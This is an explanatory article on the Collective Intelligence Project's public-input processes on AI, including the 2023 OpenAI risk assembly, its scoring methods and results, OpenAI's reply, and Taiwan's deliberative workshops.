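# Alignment assemblies and Global Dialogues: the Collective Intelligence Project's public input processes on AI

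## The Collective Intelligence Project and its case for public input

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a nonprofit that asks the public what they want from artificial intelligence (AI) and takes their answers to the companies and governments that make decisions about it. It began in 2023 with a series of "alignment assemblies", public input processes that are each tied to a specific decision about AI and to a host that can act on it. The hosts have included the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the copyright-licensing organisation Creative Commons and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Since late 2024 CIP has also run Global Dialogues, repeated rounds of questions to about 1,000 people from some 60 to 70 countries.

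*Reimagining Democracy for AI* recounts that governments, from small towns to the European Union, have convened hundreds of representative groups of citizens to deliberate. CIP took the same kind of exercise to private companies. "We need to start with where the decisions are being made," its co-founder Divya Siddarth said in Democracy Technologies' interview *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*.

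### Founders and money

Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded CIP at the start of 2023. Siddarth had worked as a political economist in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Huang as a research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Siddarth, Huang and Jasmine Wang wrote the launch announcement, though later accounts usually mention only Siddarth and Huang. They posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with finding the most useful ways to do good, and promised to put "pilots over papers".

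Philanthropy paid for the early work. In June 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $100,000 of core support under *RadicalXChange Foundation LTD*. RadicalxChange was CIP's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a project without charitable status. The Future of Life Institute listed a $150,000 grant for the assemblies that October in *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023). CIP gained its own tax-exempt status in 2024. In its *2024 Annual Report*, it thanked the Omidyar and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and Google's Jigsaw unit, among others.

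Democracy Technologies reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paid nothing for their assemblies and that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) kept editorial control. CIP's current policy is to fund itself only through charitable donations and to refuse money from commercial partnerships or contracts. The policy still allows donations from Google, a leading AI developer, through Google.org, which is again listed among the funders in CIP's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI* (2025). The same review lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft Research as organisational partners, separately from its donors.

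CIP and the AI companies are also linked through people and events. Huang helped shape OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI, and by 2025 was researching social impacts at Anthropic, according to a panel introduction in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created*. OpenAI has hosted CIP at its members' forum. Because an assembly without a willing host is only a survey, CIP needs the goodwill of the companies it hopes to influence, though these ties do not amount to a host buying a result.

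### The trilemma

In the white paper that launched the Collective Intelligence Project, its founders describe collective intelligence broadly as the technologies, processes and institutions that help a group form shared goals and work towards them. Markets and national democracies are both examples, and the founders think both have fallen behind. Markets reduce many values to price and profit, and legislatures had made little progress on social media, by then decades old, when generative AI arrived. The founders are especially concerned with "transformative technologies", advances likely to change society greatly, such as birth control, air travel or the internet. A few people and institutions tend to decide how such a technology develops early on, though its effects reach nearly everyone.

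The Collective Intelligence Project's central argument concerns what it calls the transformative technology trilemma. The three goals worth having are progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). The Project argues that political camps assume one of these must be sacrificed, and that each camp's choice, in its view, leads to a different failure.

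"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. People participate only as consumers and investors, while startups race to grow. The founders credit this approach with advances such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, but say it also spreads danger with little public oversight. For example, a startup could use CRISPR to edit pathogens. They consider AI especially hazardous under this approach because a profit-maximising market would be steering reward-maximising machines.

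"Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the technology because the public seems too slow or too hard to coordinate. The white paper's examples are China's Covid policy and the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which the founders read as an argument for total surveillance against catastrophic risks. Central control may make a pandemic response easier to organise, but planners struggle to gather information scattered through a population and can lose the public's consent, as the protests against zero-Covid showed.

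Under "shared stagnation", progress suffers. People keep power local and widely shared, and use regulation, antitrust law or outright halts to hold technology back. This brings more privacy and a fairer distribution of wealth, but the founders say the losses include underinvestment in nuclear power, public health and medicines, and neglect of problems that need large-scale coordination.

The word "trilemma" overstates the founders' argument. They believe that the trade-offs among the three goods are often "preconceived assumptions" and that a fourth path could serve all three, and they do not prove that a society can have only two. The white paper is therefore best read as a diagnosis of how political camps think, plus a bet on that fourth path. The founders acknowledge that many promising mechanisms lack the data to show how well they work in different settings. They also do not resolve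 the case in which an informed public might decide that it wants AI to develop much more slowly, so that participation itself would lead to what they call stagnation.

### Eliciting values, then remaking institutions

The first half of the proposed remedy is value elicitation, which means finding out what overlapping groups of people want and combining their conflicting answers. The founders regard national voting as too crude an input for technology policy and point instead to newer tools: quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same issue uses more of a voter's credits than the last; liquid democracy, in which people may vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust; citizens' assemblies chosen by lot; and online discussion platforms. One of their first planned projects was a citizens' assembly on decisions about deploying language models, the kind of AI that produces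 text.

The second half of the case concerns institutions. Knowing what people want is not enough if the organisation building the technology has strong reasons to do something else. The founders single out the venture-funded startup, a model that suits small companies that need to grow fast but is much less suited to infrastructure a whole society depends on. Their main proposal is a "CI Corporation" whose investors would accept a cap on their returns. They also suggest that organisations could elect their boards democratically or give a board seat to a collective decision process.

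The alignment assemblies carry out only the first half. A company that hosts one keeps the same owners, board and incentives. Huang conceded in an interview with Hannah Scott (Scott, *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*) that much of the institutional work was "very blue sky" and relied on long-term innovation. The white paper's argument therefore gives a reason to expect limited results from public input alone.

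### What a developer decides

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text in almost any manner. The developer then trains it towards some answers and away from others, using examples that people have written, ratings of competing answers, or a list of principles that a model uses to check drafts. Somebody has to choose what goes into all of these, which means deciding, for example, whether the model should answer a question about drug doses frankly, take sides in a political argument, or correct a user who is clearly both wrong and upset.

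Besides training the model, the developer decides which dangers to test for, how bad a test result has to be to delay a release, who may use the model and for what, and what to watch for after release. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* page highlights three such decisions: when and how to release models, what counts as acceptable risk, and which principles should underlie a model's behaviour. CIP writes that, by default, a small percentage of the people likely to be affected make these decisions. Engineering knowledge helps with all three but does not settle them, because each requires judging whose interests matter and how much.

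### Four ways of asking the public

An ordinary opinion poll asks a sample of people fixed questions and counts the answers. It is cheap and scales well, but the pollster decides in advance what people can say. IE University's *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking* describes the usual trade-off between large polls, which ask narrow, often leading questions, and focus groups, which yield detailed opinions from a handful of people.

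In a wiki-survey, participants vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on, which gives the pollster less control over what is asked. On the platform All Our Ideas, which CIP used with OpenAI, people compare two statements at a time and choose one, as Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains. These choices show people's priorities but not whether they approve of a statement, since a statement can win most of its comparisons merely because the alternatives are worse. Polis, the other wiki-survey tool in CIP's early work, shows one statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass, so its results show how many people agree with each statement.

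Unlike either kind of survey, a deliberative poll has people learn about the topic before they give their final answers. Researchers survey a sample, give its members balanced reading, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The main finding is the change between the two surveys. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran one on generative AI with 1,545 participants in several countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, justifies the approach on the grounds that people affected by a policy should have a chance to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. CIP estimated that in-person deliberative polls cost $1 million to $2 million each, and global citizens' assemblies more than $10 million.

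A collective dialogue combines features of a survey and a discussion. Many people join an online session, answer an open question in their own words and vote on a selection of one another's answers. Software then estimates how much support each answer would have had from the whole group. *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) describes the wider family of such tools as taking a group and a prompt as inputs and allowing focused, simultaneous communication among large numbers of people. Unlike poll respondents, participants see what others think. But they do not argue face to face over several hours, so a collective dialogue gives weaker evidence of what people would conclude after reflection.

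CIP chose the lighter formats mainly for speed. Huang told Scott that citizens' assemblies are "super useful" but expensive, and slow compared with the pace at which a technology company makes consequential decisions. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a partner in the assemblies, preferred to combine an open online platform to set the agenda with a group chosen by lottery to build the consensus. Tang recommended this in a 2023 discussion with OpenAI staff, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Conversation with OpenAI*.

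### The committed audience

CIP presented the alignment assembly in a 2023 post, *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. "Alignment" means bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" means bringing ordinary people together, online or in person. The purpose was "connecting the public to power", which CIP thought lay with AI laboratories, their suppliers of hardware and computing, their investors, and policymakers. CIP wanted to work over months rather than the years or decades that politics usually takes.

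Two conditions distinguish an assembly from a survey whose results are sent to a company afterwards. The first is that the assembly should aim at concrete decisions its findings could influence. CIP calls this a key principle in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the report on its process with OpenAI, but acknowledges that it is not always possible to know beforehand which recommendations will be relevant. The second is a committed audience, meaning an organisation that agrees in advance to consider and respond to the results, without being bound by them. OpenAI took that role in June 2023, when it agreed to attend a roundtable with participants and respond to the report. It later responded in general terms.

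Huang also wanted the method to become a protocol that anyone outside CIP could use. The results would be pooled in one place so that companies and governments would face a growing record of what people in different countries had asked for.

### From a question to a changed decision

Huang told Scott that the organisers of an assembly first choose a decision, then an audience, a question and a tool. They then combine the answers, bring some participants together with engineers and researchers, and get the decision-maker to commit to using the input. In this theory of influence, a question leads to public input, the input leads to a response from the host, and the response leads to a changed decision.

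The question has to match a choice that is still open, and people without technical training have to be able to answer it. It is hard to meet both requirements. Siddarth told an OpenAI audience that organisers cannot simply ask members of the public to design evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how a model behaves, scored against stated criteria (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). CIP instead asked people what worried them and left experts to work out what was testable, which gives those experts a good deal of influence. A question fitted to a developer's pending choices also tends to leave out whether the developer should build the system at all, which Huang had identified as a question that ordinary user-centred design fails to address.

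For public input to carry weight, participants must resemble the people the decision affects, and the method must report their disagreements fairly. The first assemblies with developers included only Americans, although people around the world use the developers' products. Siddarth said in The New York Times' *Can A.I. and Democracy Fix Each Other* (2023) that elites had polarised over AI while the general public was still uncertain, which left room for consensus. That uncertainty is also a reason for caution, because question wording can more easily sway people who have not made up their minds.

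The committed audience only partly secures the third link, because a company can fulfil a promise to respond with a polite letter. Tang suggested a firmer version to OpenAI, in which the host would pledge in advance to answer the ten statements with the widest support, or every statement above 85% agreement. The host could still refuse a request but would have to respond to it. Companies may also take part for reasons other than guidance, and one that mainly wants legitimacy can have it as soon as it replies. In another discussion, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, Tang said that the laboratories saw the assemblies partly as a regular customer survey and partly as a source of "an air of democratic legitimacy", and conceded that this might be "a bit of an abuse" of the term.

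The last link is the hardest to establish. The host must do something it would not otherwise have done, and outsiders must be able to tell. Developers rarely explain why they changed a model, and a popular request may match what they already planned. CIP has since added a step here, in which it tries to turn public answers into evaluations that developers can run.

### The Summit for Democracy pilot

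CIP and Tang launched the first assembly at the end of March 2023 to coincide with the second Summit for Democracy, an international meeting convened by the White House. The assembly's subject was the effect of generative AI on democracy. CIP's page *Share your views on Generative AI* offered five prompts, including how such tools might change what people regard as knowledge or truth and how they might improve democratic institutions. CIP promised to use the results to map the debate and shape later discussions that would inform decisions by AI labs and policymakers.

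CIP later described the core question as what "global policymakers" thought, and the participants as a wide set drawn from the summit. Tang recalled that a diverse group, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei and staff of leading AI laboratories, came to a public talk that Tang gave with CIP in California during the same trip. The votes were anonymous, so nobody can separate the views of officials from those of AI researchers or interested members of the public. CIP stated on the page that the exercise was not meant to be fully representative and could not be.

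Participants used Polis to write short statements and vote on other people's. They were encouraged to rewrite any statement that was almost right. The votes form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis reduces that grid to a flat map by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the few directions along which voters differ most. It then sorts nearby voters into groups. Colin Megill of the nonprofit that maintains Polis described the result to The New York Times as "a map of the opinion space".

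Polis can also rank statements by bridging, which measures support across differing groups instead of total support. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), then multiplies the estimates together. For example, a group of 90 people and a group of 10 might all vote on two statements. If 80 people in the large group and 1 in the small group agree with the first statement, it has 81% support overall but scores only 0.88 × 0.17, or about 0.15. If 65 and 7 agree with the second, its overall support is lower, at 72%, but it scores 0.72 × 0.67, or about 0.48, and ranks far higher.

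Tang told OpenAI that this design keeps a majority from drowning out a minority, and that 10,000 people who voted identically would merge into one point on the map. The first claim is true of the ranking, but the second is overstated. The principal component analysis used to make the map counts each voter separately, so a large enough bloc can change the groups by shifting the axes.

Participants at the summit split most sharply over talk of human extinction. One group rejected the statement that people who warn that AI might kill everyone are adding to the hype and damaging the debate, and the other embraced it. According to Tang, the first group thought that only a comparison with nuclear weapons would get safety taken seriously, while the second thought such talk was crying wolf and left people paralysed.

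Outside that dispute, Tang found more consensus than disagreement. Participants on both sides recognised deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and election disinformation as short-term risks. Tang explained the consensus by saying that people stop fighting over their main disagreement once they can see it stated plainly, and then find that they agree with most of their neighbours on most things.

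The OpenAI staff reasonably objected in the same conversation that general statements attract agreement because they are general, and that support falls as details are added. Tang accepted that vague statements are hard to act on, but valued them as a sign of good faith early in a discussion, and advised running Polis for longer than a week so that participants had time to add specifics. Nearly everyone can agree that election disinformation is a danger, for example, but that agreement does little to help a developer decide which requests for political text its model should refuse.

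The organisers shared the findings with leading laboratories and urged them to hold more detailed discussions, according to a transcript from PDIS, Tang's government innovation office. Tang later judged that Polis works best at this early discovery stage, when nobody yet knows what the parties think. By that standard the pilot succeeded, but it tested only the first half of CIP's chain, because no organisation had a particular decision to make or had promised to respond.

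The processes that followed had more definite partners:

| Date | Process | Host or partner |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Generative AI and democracy | None; launched with Audrey Tang at the Summit for Democracy |
| June 2023 | Which AI risks to measure and reduce | OpenAI |
| Mid-2023 | Taiwan's response to generative AI | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Late 2023 | Principles for a model's behaviour | Anthropic |
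| Late 2023 | Use of openly licensed work in AI training | Creative Commons |
| March 2024 | Integrity of online information | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Late 2024 | First Global Dialogues pilot | Remesh and Prolific, which supplied the platform and the participants |
| February 2025 onwards | Regular Global Dialogues, six of them in 2025 | Various |

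## The 2023 assembly on AI risks with OpenAI

Unlike the Summit for Democracy pilot, CIP's next assembly had a committed audience, OpenAI. Over two weeks in June 2023, CIP asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. Participants ranked one another's answers along with statements CIP had written. Six participants then met with OpenAI at a roundtable. CIP published its findings and recommendations that October, along with a reply from OpenAI.

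### Choosing the question and the sample

CIP considered the whole process of developing a model, from training data to terms of service, before it chose evaluations as the decision to influence. In OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded discussion with the company, Siddarth explained that CIP chose evaluations because people have to understand what a model can do before they can make legitimate decisions about it. Evaluations also suit a divided public because tests for manipulation and bias can exist side by side, without anyone first having to settle which concern matters more. Lama Ahmad, the policy researcher who represented OpenAI, doubted at first that this was the right question, but came to value it because AI companies already use evaluations to understand their models.

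CIP wanted to know which risks of language models the US public would like to see measured and reduced, and how. Participants answered a simpler prompt by completing the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ..."

The sample matched the census on gender, age, income and region; 37.3% of participants lived in the South and 16.8% had incomes below $25,000. CIP's published breakdown does not cover race, education or political views. Huang said in the discussion with OpenAI that a survey of users alone "might just find the most enthusiastic people in the room". But a representative sample includes more people who know or care little about the subject. CIP told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. This may have encouraged careful answers, but also the view that AI needs governing.

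OpenAI also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users. CIP's report has no separate results for them, and CIP does not say whether the published scores include their votes.

CIP wrote 92 seed statements so that the first voters had something to compare. It worked backwards from evaluations that someone might build, covering the kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should do the measuring and how often. For example, the seed "The language model does not pretend to be human" represented concern about systems that appear human. Participants added 44 statements that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136.

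### How the scoring works

Participants on All Our Ideas can vote on as many pairs of statements as they like. Suppose the pool contains only three statements, A, B and C, and each pair receives ten votes. Voters prefer A to B eight times, A to C six times and C to B seven times. A then has 14 wins and 6 losses, C has 11 wins and 9 losses, and B has 5 wins and 15 losses.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its "priority score" as a ratio of wins to losses. Taken literally, that would give A a score of 14/6, or 2.3. But the published scores run from 20 to 67, and a true ratio of 67 would mean 67 wins for every loss. They fit a different formula, which Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, give for the live results on All Our Ideas, the platform they helped to develop:

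score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

With this formula, A scores 68, C scores 55 and B scores 27. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that a statement wins. The top statement in CIP's survey scored 67, so it won about two-thirds of its comparisons, while the bottom statement scored 20 and won about one in five.

The added 1 and 2 start every new statement at 50 and only slightly reduce the effect of its first few votes. A statement that has won its only comparison scores 67, the same as one with 199 wins and 99 losses. A statement that has lost its only three comparisons scores 20. CIP's report includes no vote totals or margins of error, so readers cannot judge how reliable any single score is.

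Salganik and Levy treat the formula as a quick approximation with two faults. It gives a statement the same credit for beating a popular rival as for beating an unpopular one, and it counts votes instead of people. Their preferred method estimates the value θ that each person places on each statement. The chance that person j prefers a to b is then Φ(θ<sub>ja</sub> − θ<sub>jb</sub>), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance and a difference of 1 into 84%. A statement's score is its average chance of winning across all people and rivals. Computing the scores took about 36 hours for each of the two surveys they studied, one for New York City and one for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from the quick formula, so using the formula probably had little effect on the broad order of CIP's ranking.

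Counting votes is a bigger problem for the claim that the results represent Americans, because someone who casts 100 votes has 100 times the influence of someone who casts one. In the New York and OECD surveys, contributions were so uneven that keeping exactly ten responses from each person who gave at least ten, and dropping everyone else's, would have discarded about 75% of the data. CIP matched its participants to the census, but unless it also corrected for uneven voting, the scores give more weight to the participants who voted most.

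### What participants put first and last

These were the five highest and five lowest statements, in shortened form:

| Participants wanted to make sure that... | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on it | 67 |
| Regulation is sufficient to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
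| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| People do not become overly attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
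| AI has no regulations or disclaimers and can "run wild" | 20 |

CIP drew four findings from the survey and the roundtable. People want regulation and reject a "Wild West"; they care more about good governance than about any specific risk; they want to avoid relying too much on technology they do not understand; and they worry about misuse. To support the finding on governance, CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by average score:

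| Rank | Category | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI (such as systems "taking over") | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (monopolies, arms races, open source) | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 |
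| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of heavy-handed rules) | 3 |

The counts add up to 166 although the pool had only 136 statements, so some evidently belong to more than one category.

### How well the findings hold up

Of the four findings, the preference for regulation is the best supported, at least in its direction. *The AI Safety Majority*, a more recent US poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also found majority support for federal oversight of advanced AI, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. That range shows how much the wording of a question can affect the result. In CIP's survey, the statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons finished third from the bottom, so participants did not simply favour whichever statement promised the strictest control. CIP's discussion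 of this finding cites the two permissive statements at the bottom but leaves out the nuclear one.

CIP's claim that governance matters more to people than any specific risk is less well supported. The two leading categories have only five statements each. More importantly, governance statements are broad. Someone afraid of scams can vote for "sufficient regulations" over a statement about copyright because regulation might deal with scams. A high score for governance may therefore reflect worry about many specific risks rather than a belief that governance matters more than any of them. The OpenAI staff who spoke with Tang had raised much the same objection to general statements in the Summit for Democracy pilot.

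Small differences in wording also mattered, or else the scores were noisy. A statement about models that people use "to spread misinformation" ranked 8th, while one about models "used for disinformation" ranked 35th. Disinformation is deliberate, but probably few voters cared that much about the distinction. Excluding the top and bottom five, 126 statements fell within about 26 points, or about five per point. Ranks in the middle of the list therefore deserve little weight, since a shift of a few points could move a statement 20 places or more.

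One of the bottom five statements, that the model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with", is probably missing the word "not". If so, people who voted against it were objecting to flattery by chatbots, and its low score does not mean that they considered the problem unimportant.

The misuse finding has better support, since three of the top five statements were about preventing harmful uses. CIP also says that people worried more about misuse than about the tools working badly, but those two categories ranked only one place apart, in fourth and fifth.

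### Why participants' own statements won

Participants wrote all five top statements, though they contributed only 44 of the 136. If authorship had no effect on ranking, the chance of this would be (44/136) × (43/135) × (42/134) × (41/133) × (40/132), or about 0.3%. Citizens Foundation, which runs All Our Ideas, concludes that the public expanded an expert agenda rather than simply validating it.

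Salganik and Levy found a similar pattern. Participants wrote eight of the top ten ideas in the New York survey and seven in the OECD's. Their ideas were worse on average than the seeds, so Salganik and Levy attributed the pattern to the number of participants' ideas and the wider spread of their scores. Number alone could explain both results, because participants had written 91% of the active ideas in New York and 81% in the OECD survey, and would have had about nine and eight of the top ten by chance. In CIP's pool, participants wrote only 32% of the ideas, so number cannot explain the result there.

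Luck might explain a wider spread of scores, because statements that join late have fewer votes, and scores with fewer votes are more extreme. If CIP's participants cast 20 votes each, in line with the New York and OECD averages, each statement would appear in about 290 comparisons, and luck would typically move an average statement's score by about 3 points. A statement that joined on the last day might appear in only about 20 comparisons, and luck would typically move its score by 10 points. It is quite possible for an average statement to score 67 by luck with 20 comparisons, but almost impossible with 290.

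All Our Ideas guards against this with what Salganik and Levy call a "catch up" algorithm. Up to a cap, it shows pairs in proportion to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes a pair already has, so a new pair appears four times as often as one with three votes. If the 2023 survey still used this algorithm, one or two late statements might have reached the top five by luck, but luck could explain all five only if most of them arrived near the end. CIP's report doesn't give the submission dates needed to check this.

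Timing could also matter because people can vote on a statement only after it appears. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that teams in a separate OpenAI grant programme found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Any alarming news in the second week would have affected votes on new statements more than votes on old ones.

The winning statements most likely did well because they are broad. The statement about controls combines fact-checking, hate speech, violence and harmful questions, so a voter who cares about any of these has a reason to choose it. CIP wrote its seed statements to represent specific concerns that might lead to specific tests. It would have needed equally broad seeds to find out whether the public had noticed something experts missed, and an expert list would be unlikely to omit regulation or the prevention of harm. Salganik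 and Levy distinguish new information from new ways of expressing a known idea, and most of the top five statements look like new ways of expressing known ideas. The public's wording was vaguer in CIP's survey, whereas in New York it was more specific than the officials' wording. The public's top idea there was to ban fracking in the city's watershed, where staff would have written "protect the watershed".

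### What the survey left out

CIP set its moderation rules in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense ("Kkk"), and offensive or irrelevant statements, and it rewrote some statements that had confusing grammar. It also removed statements it could not act on. CIP's example is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

No one can build a test of a model from that sentence, so the rule made sense for a process about evaluations. But CIP kept "let it run wild", which can't be turned into a test either. The pool therefore contained an extreme statement against restraint and no matching one for giving up AI. CIP could report that voters "categorically" rejected the first, but nobody could learn how the second would have fared. It might have done badly, as the nuclear comparison did. Still, the concern was not a fringe one, since polling at the time found more Americans in favour of a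 pause in AI research than against one.

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* does not report how many statements were rejected. The number can be large. New York's officials approved 244 of the 464 ideas that people submitted, and the OECD approved 231 of 534, though they removed only duplicates and inappropriate ideas. CIP deserves credit for publishing an example that counts against its own rule. But the rule settled in advance whether to build AI, the kind of question Huang had wanted public input to cover. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) criticises OpenAI's grant programme on similar grounds, arguing that if developers decide a model's purpose beforehand, the process is "participatory in name only".

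The prompt and the seed statements had a less obvious influence. The wording "I want to make sure" encourages people to name safeguards and is an awkward way to express hopes for AI or fears of losing its benefits. Only three statements opposed heavy-handed rules, apparently including the crude demands to let AI run wild and speak freely. A milder statement, such as one saying that rules should not keep useful tools from disabled people, might have scored much better. One participant with a visual impairment, who relied heavily on AI, wrote about this tension between its benefits and its risks in a free-form answer.

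### The roundtable

CIP asked participants whether they would like to attend a discussion with OpenAI. It spoke with the first few volunteers for 15 to 30 minutes each to check that they were serious and available, then chose six. They were not a representative group, and CIP did not present them as one. The meeting was meant to let them talk about their own experience and comment on CIP's draft recommendations.

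Most of the evidence on overreliance comes from the roundtable. The survey's top statement combined understanding AI with not depending on it too much, so the votes can't show which idea people supported. Cognitive impact, the category closest to the worry that AI will weaken people's thinking, ranked only 12th. At the roundtable, a woman who used ChatGPT daily compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and feared that AI would do the same to critical thinking. "I see myself falling into that same trap," she said. Another participant expected AI to make better decisions than people do, and feared that governments and others would come to rely on it until individuals lost control of their lives.

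The discussion also revealed some basic misunderstandings. One participant had thought he could "teach" a chatbot traits, but learned that chatbots do not generally update themselves from their conversations. He asked where he could have found this out. His question supports CIP's call for clearer public information more firmly than a survey score would.

### Six recommendations

CIP addressed its recommendations mainly to companies. It wanted them to:

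1. Monitor the effects of their models after release.
2. Create evaluations for overreliance.
3. Show that they enforce their acceptable-use policies.
4. Share data on how people use the models.
5. Invest in public literacy and accessible information.
6. Create forums for public input and give them power.

Only the second is an evaluation, although CIP had designed the process around evaluations. CIP acknowledged that the top concerns "tended to go beyond the scope of evaluations". Under the proposal for overreliance, researchers could compare how often users accept the same false information from a model and from a person, and run longer studies of what happens to users' skills. On enforcement, CIP pointed to reports that judges in six countries, including Colombia, India and Britain, had used ChatGPT to write decisions, despite OpenAI's ban on its use for high-risk government decisions.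 It suggested that companies publish totals for misuse and their action against it, as YouTube does.

The votes support some of CIP's recommendations more directly than others. Two statements about assessing harms after release, which ranked 22nd and 33rd, directly support the call for monitoring. CIP cites no statement to support its call for usage data, but reasons that outsiders need such data to find the risks that people fear. For public forums it relies mainly on the roundtable and on its own experience of the process, and because CIP runs such forums, it has an interest in recommending them. In the July discussion with OpenAI, Huang had already described the step from public input to policy recommendations as an interpretation that people might not trust, and proposed publishing nearly everything so that they could check it.

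### OpenAI's reply

In the two paragraphs it contributed to CIP's report, OpenAI accepted that overreliance, the problem the public had ranked first, needed "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation". OpenAI had already described overreliance in the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks, as excessive trust in and dependence on a model, which can leave mistakes unnoticed.

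Most of the reply lists work already under way. OpenAI cited its White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it runs with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as evidence that it shares what it learns about its systems' effects. On literacy, it referred to recent blog posts. On public input, it cited its grants to ten teams for experiments in "democratic inputs", a programme that OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* says was announced in May 2023, a month before the assembly. It also cited its Red Teaming Network, whose members look for weaknesses in its models, but OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* invites "domain experts", not the general public, to apply.

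OpenAI's only new promise was a general one. It said it was "committed to advancing research initiatives and fostering partnerships aligned with the report's recommendations", but named no evaluation, budget or date. It did not respond to the request for proof that it enforces its usage policies, offer to publish a breakdown of how people use its models, or mention the public's second-highest priority, sufficient regulation. Tang had suggested that OpenAI pledge to answer each of the ten most widely supported statements, which would have required it to address regulation.

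OpenAI had kept its promise to respond, but more had been expected. On its *Alignment Assemblies* page, the Collective Intelligence Project states that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria", and Andresen repeated this on OpenAI's forum in September 2023. The reply does not mention release criteria. Ahmad had said that one reason to go slowly is that a change in training can have unintended consequences for very many people. She had also suggested that OpenAI could publicly discuss its decisions and explain why it did or did not act. The reply does not explain why it leaves some recommendations aside.

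Most of the OpenAI grant teams interviewed for *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* were happy with the experience and found the company "admirably hands off". But by 2024 OpenAI had still not clearly explained how it would use public input, though it ran its own survey about its models' behaviour in 2025.

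## Taiwan's assemblies on generative AI and online information

Unlike OpenAI, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was part of a government that could regulate technology companies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced on 25 May 2023 that it had become an official CIP partner. Under Tang, it held two workshops on generative AI that year and a much larger deliberative poll in March 2024. Tang has since credited the poll with leading to a law on fraudulent online advertising. If that is right, the poll influenced a binding decision, which the assembly with OpenAI did not.

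### The Ideathon and the 2023 workshops

The partnership first asked how Taiwan should respond to generative AI. The Cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs hoped to inform policymakers and developers. It attached the discussion to the Ideathon, a contest for ideas, and opened an online vote on Polis, the wiki-survey tool used in the Summit for Democracy pilot. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to the ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. The average participant voted on about 21 statements, or a sixth of the total.

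Labelling was the most popular idea. Of the 145 people who voted on it, 95% agreed that AI-generated content should identify its sources. Training civil servants before they use AI had 92% support, and 88% wanted standards for AI to take account of different cultures, not just one country's views. Some other high scores came from few votes. A statement calling AI a tool that makes people more efficient had 100% support, but only 27 people voted on it.

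Participants were almost evenly split on whether they could trust the government to use AI in its own work. Of 48 voters, 36% agreed and 35% disagreed. The 35% figure comes from the Chinese draft, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*. The ministry's English page gives it as 5%, a misprint.

The ministry hired researchers at National Chengchi University to turn the vote into an agenda. They chose six topics: the government's internal use of AI, regulation, identifying reliable information, open data, intellectual property, and the effects on education and thinking. Workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September had 95 participants in total. Each opened with a short play in which an office worker used AI to enter a picture competition hours before the deadline and a schoolboy lost control of his face-swapping software. Participants then divided into six tables, one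 for each topic. They discussed AI's effects on society in the first round and possible policy responses in the second.

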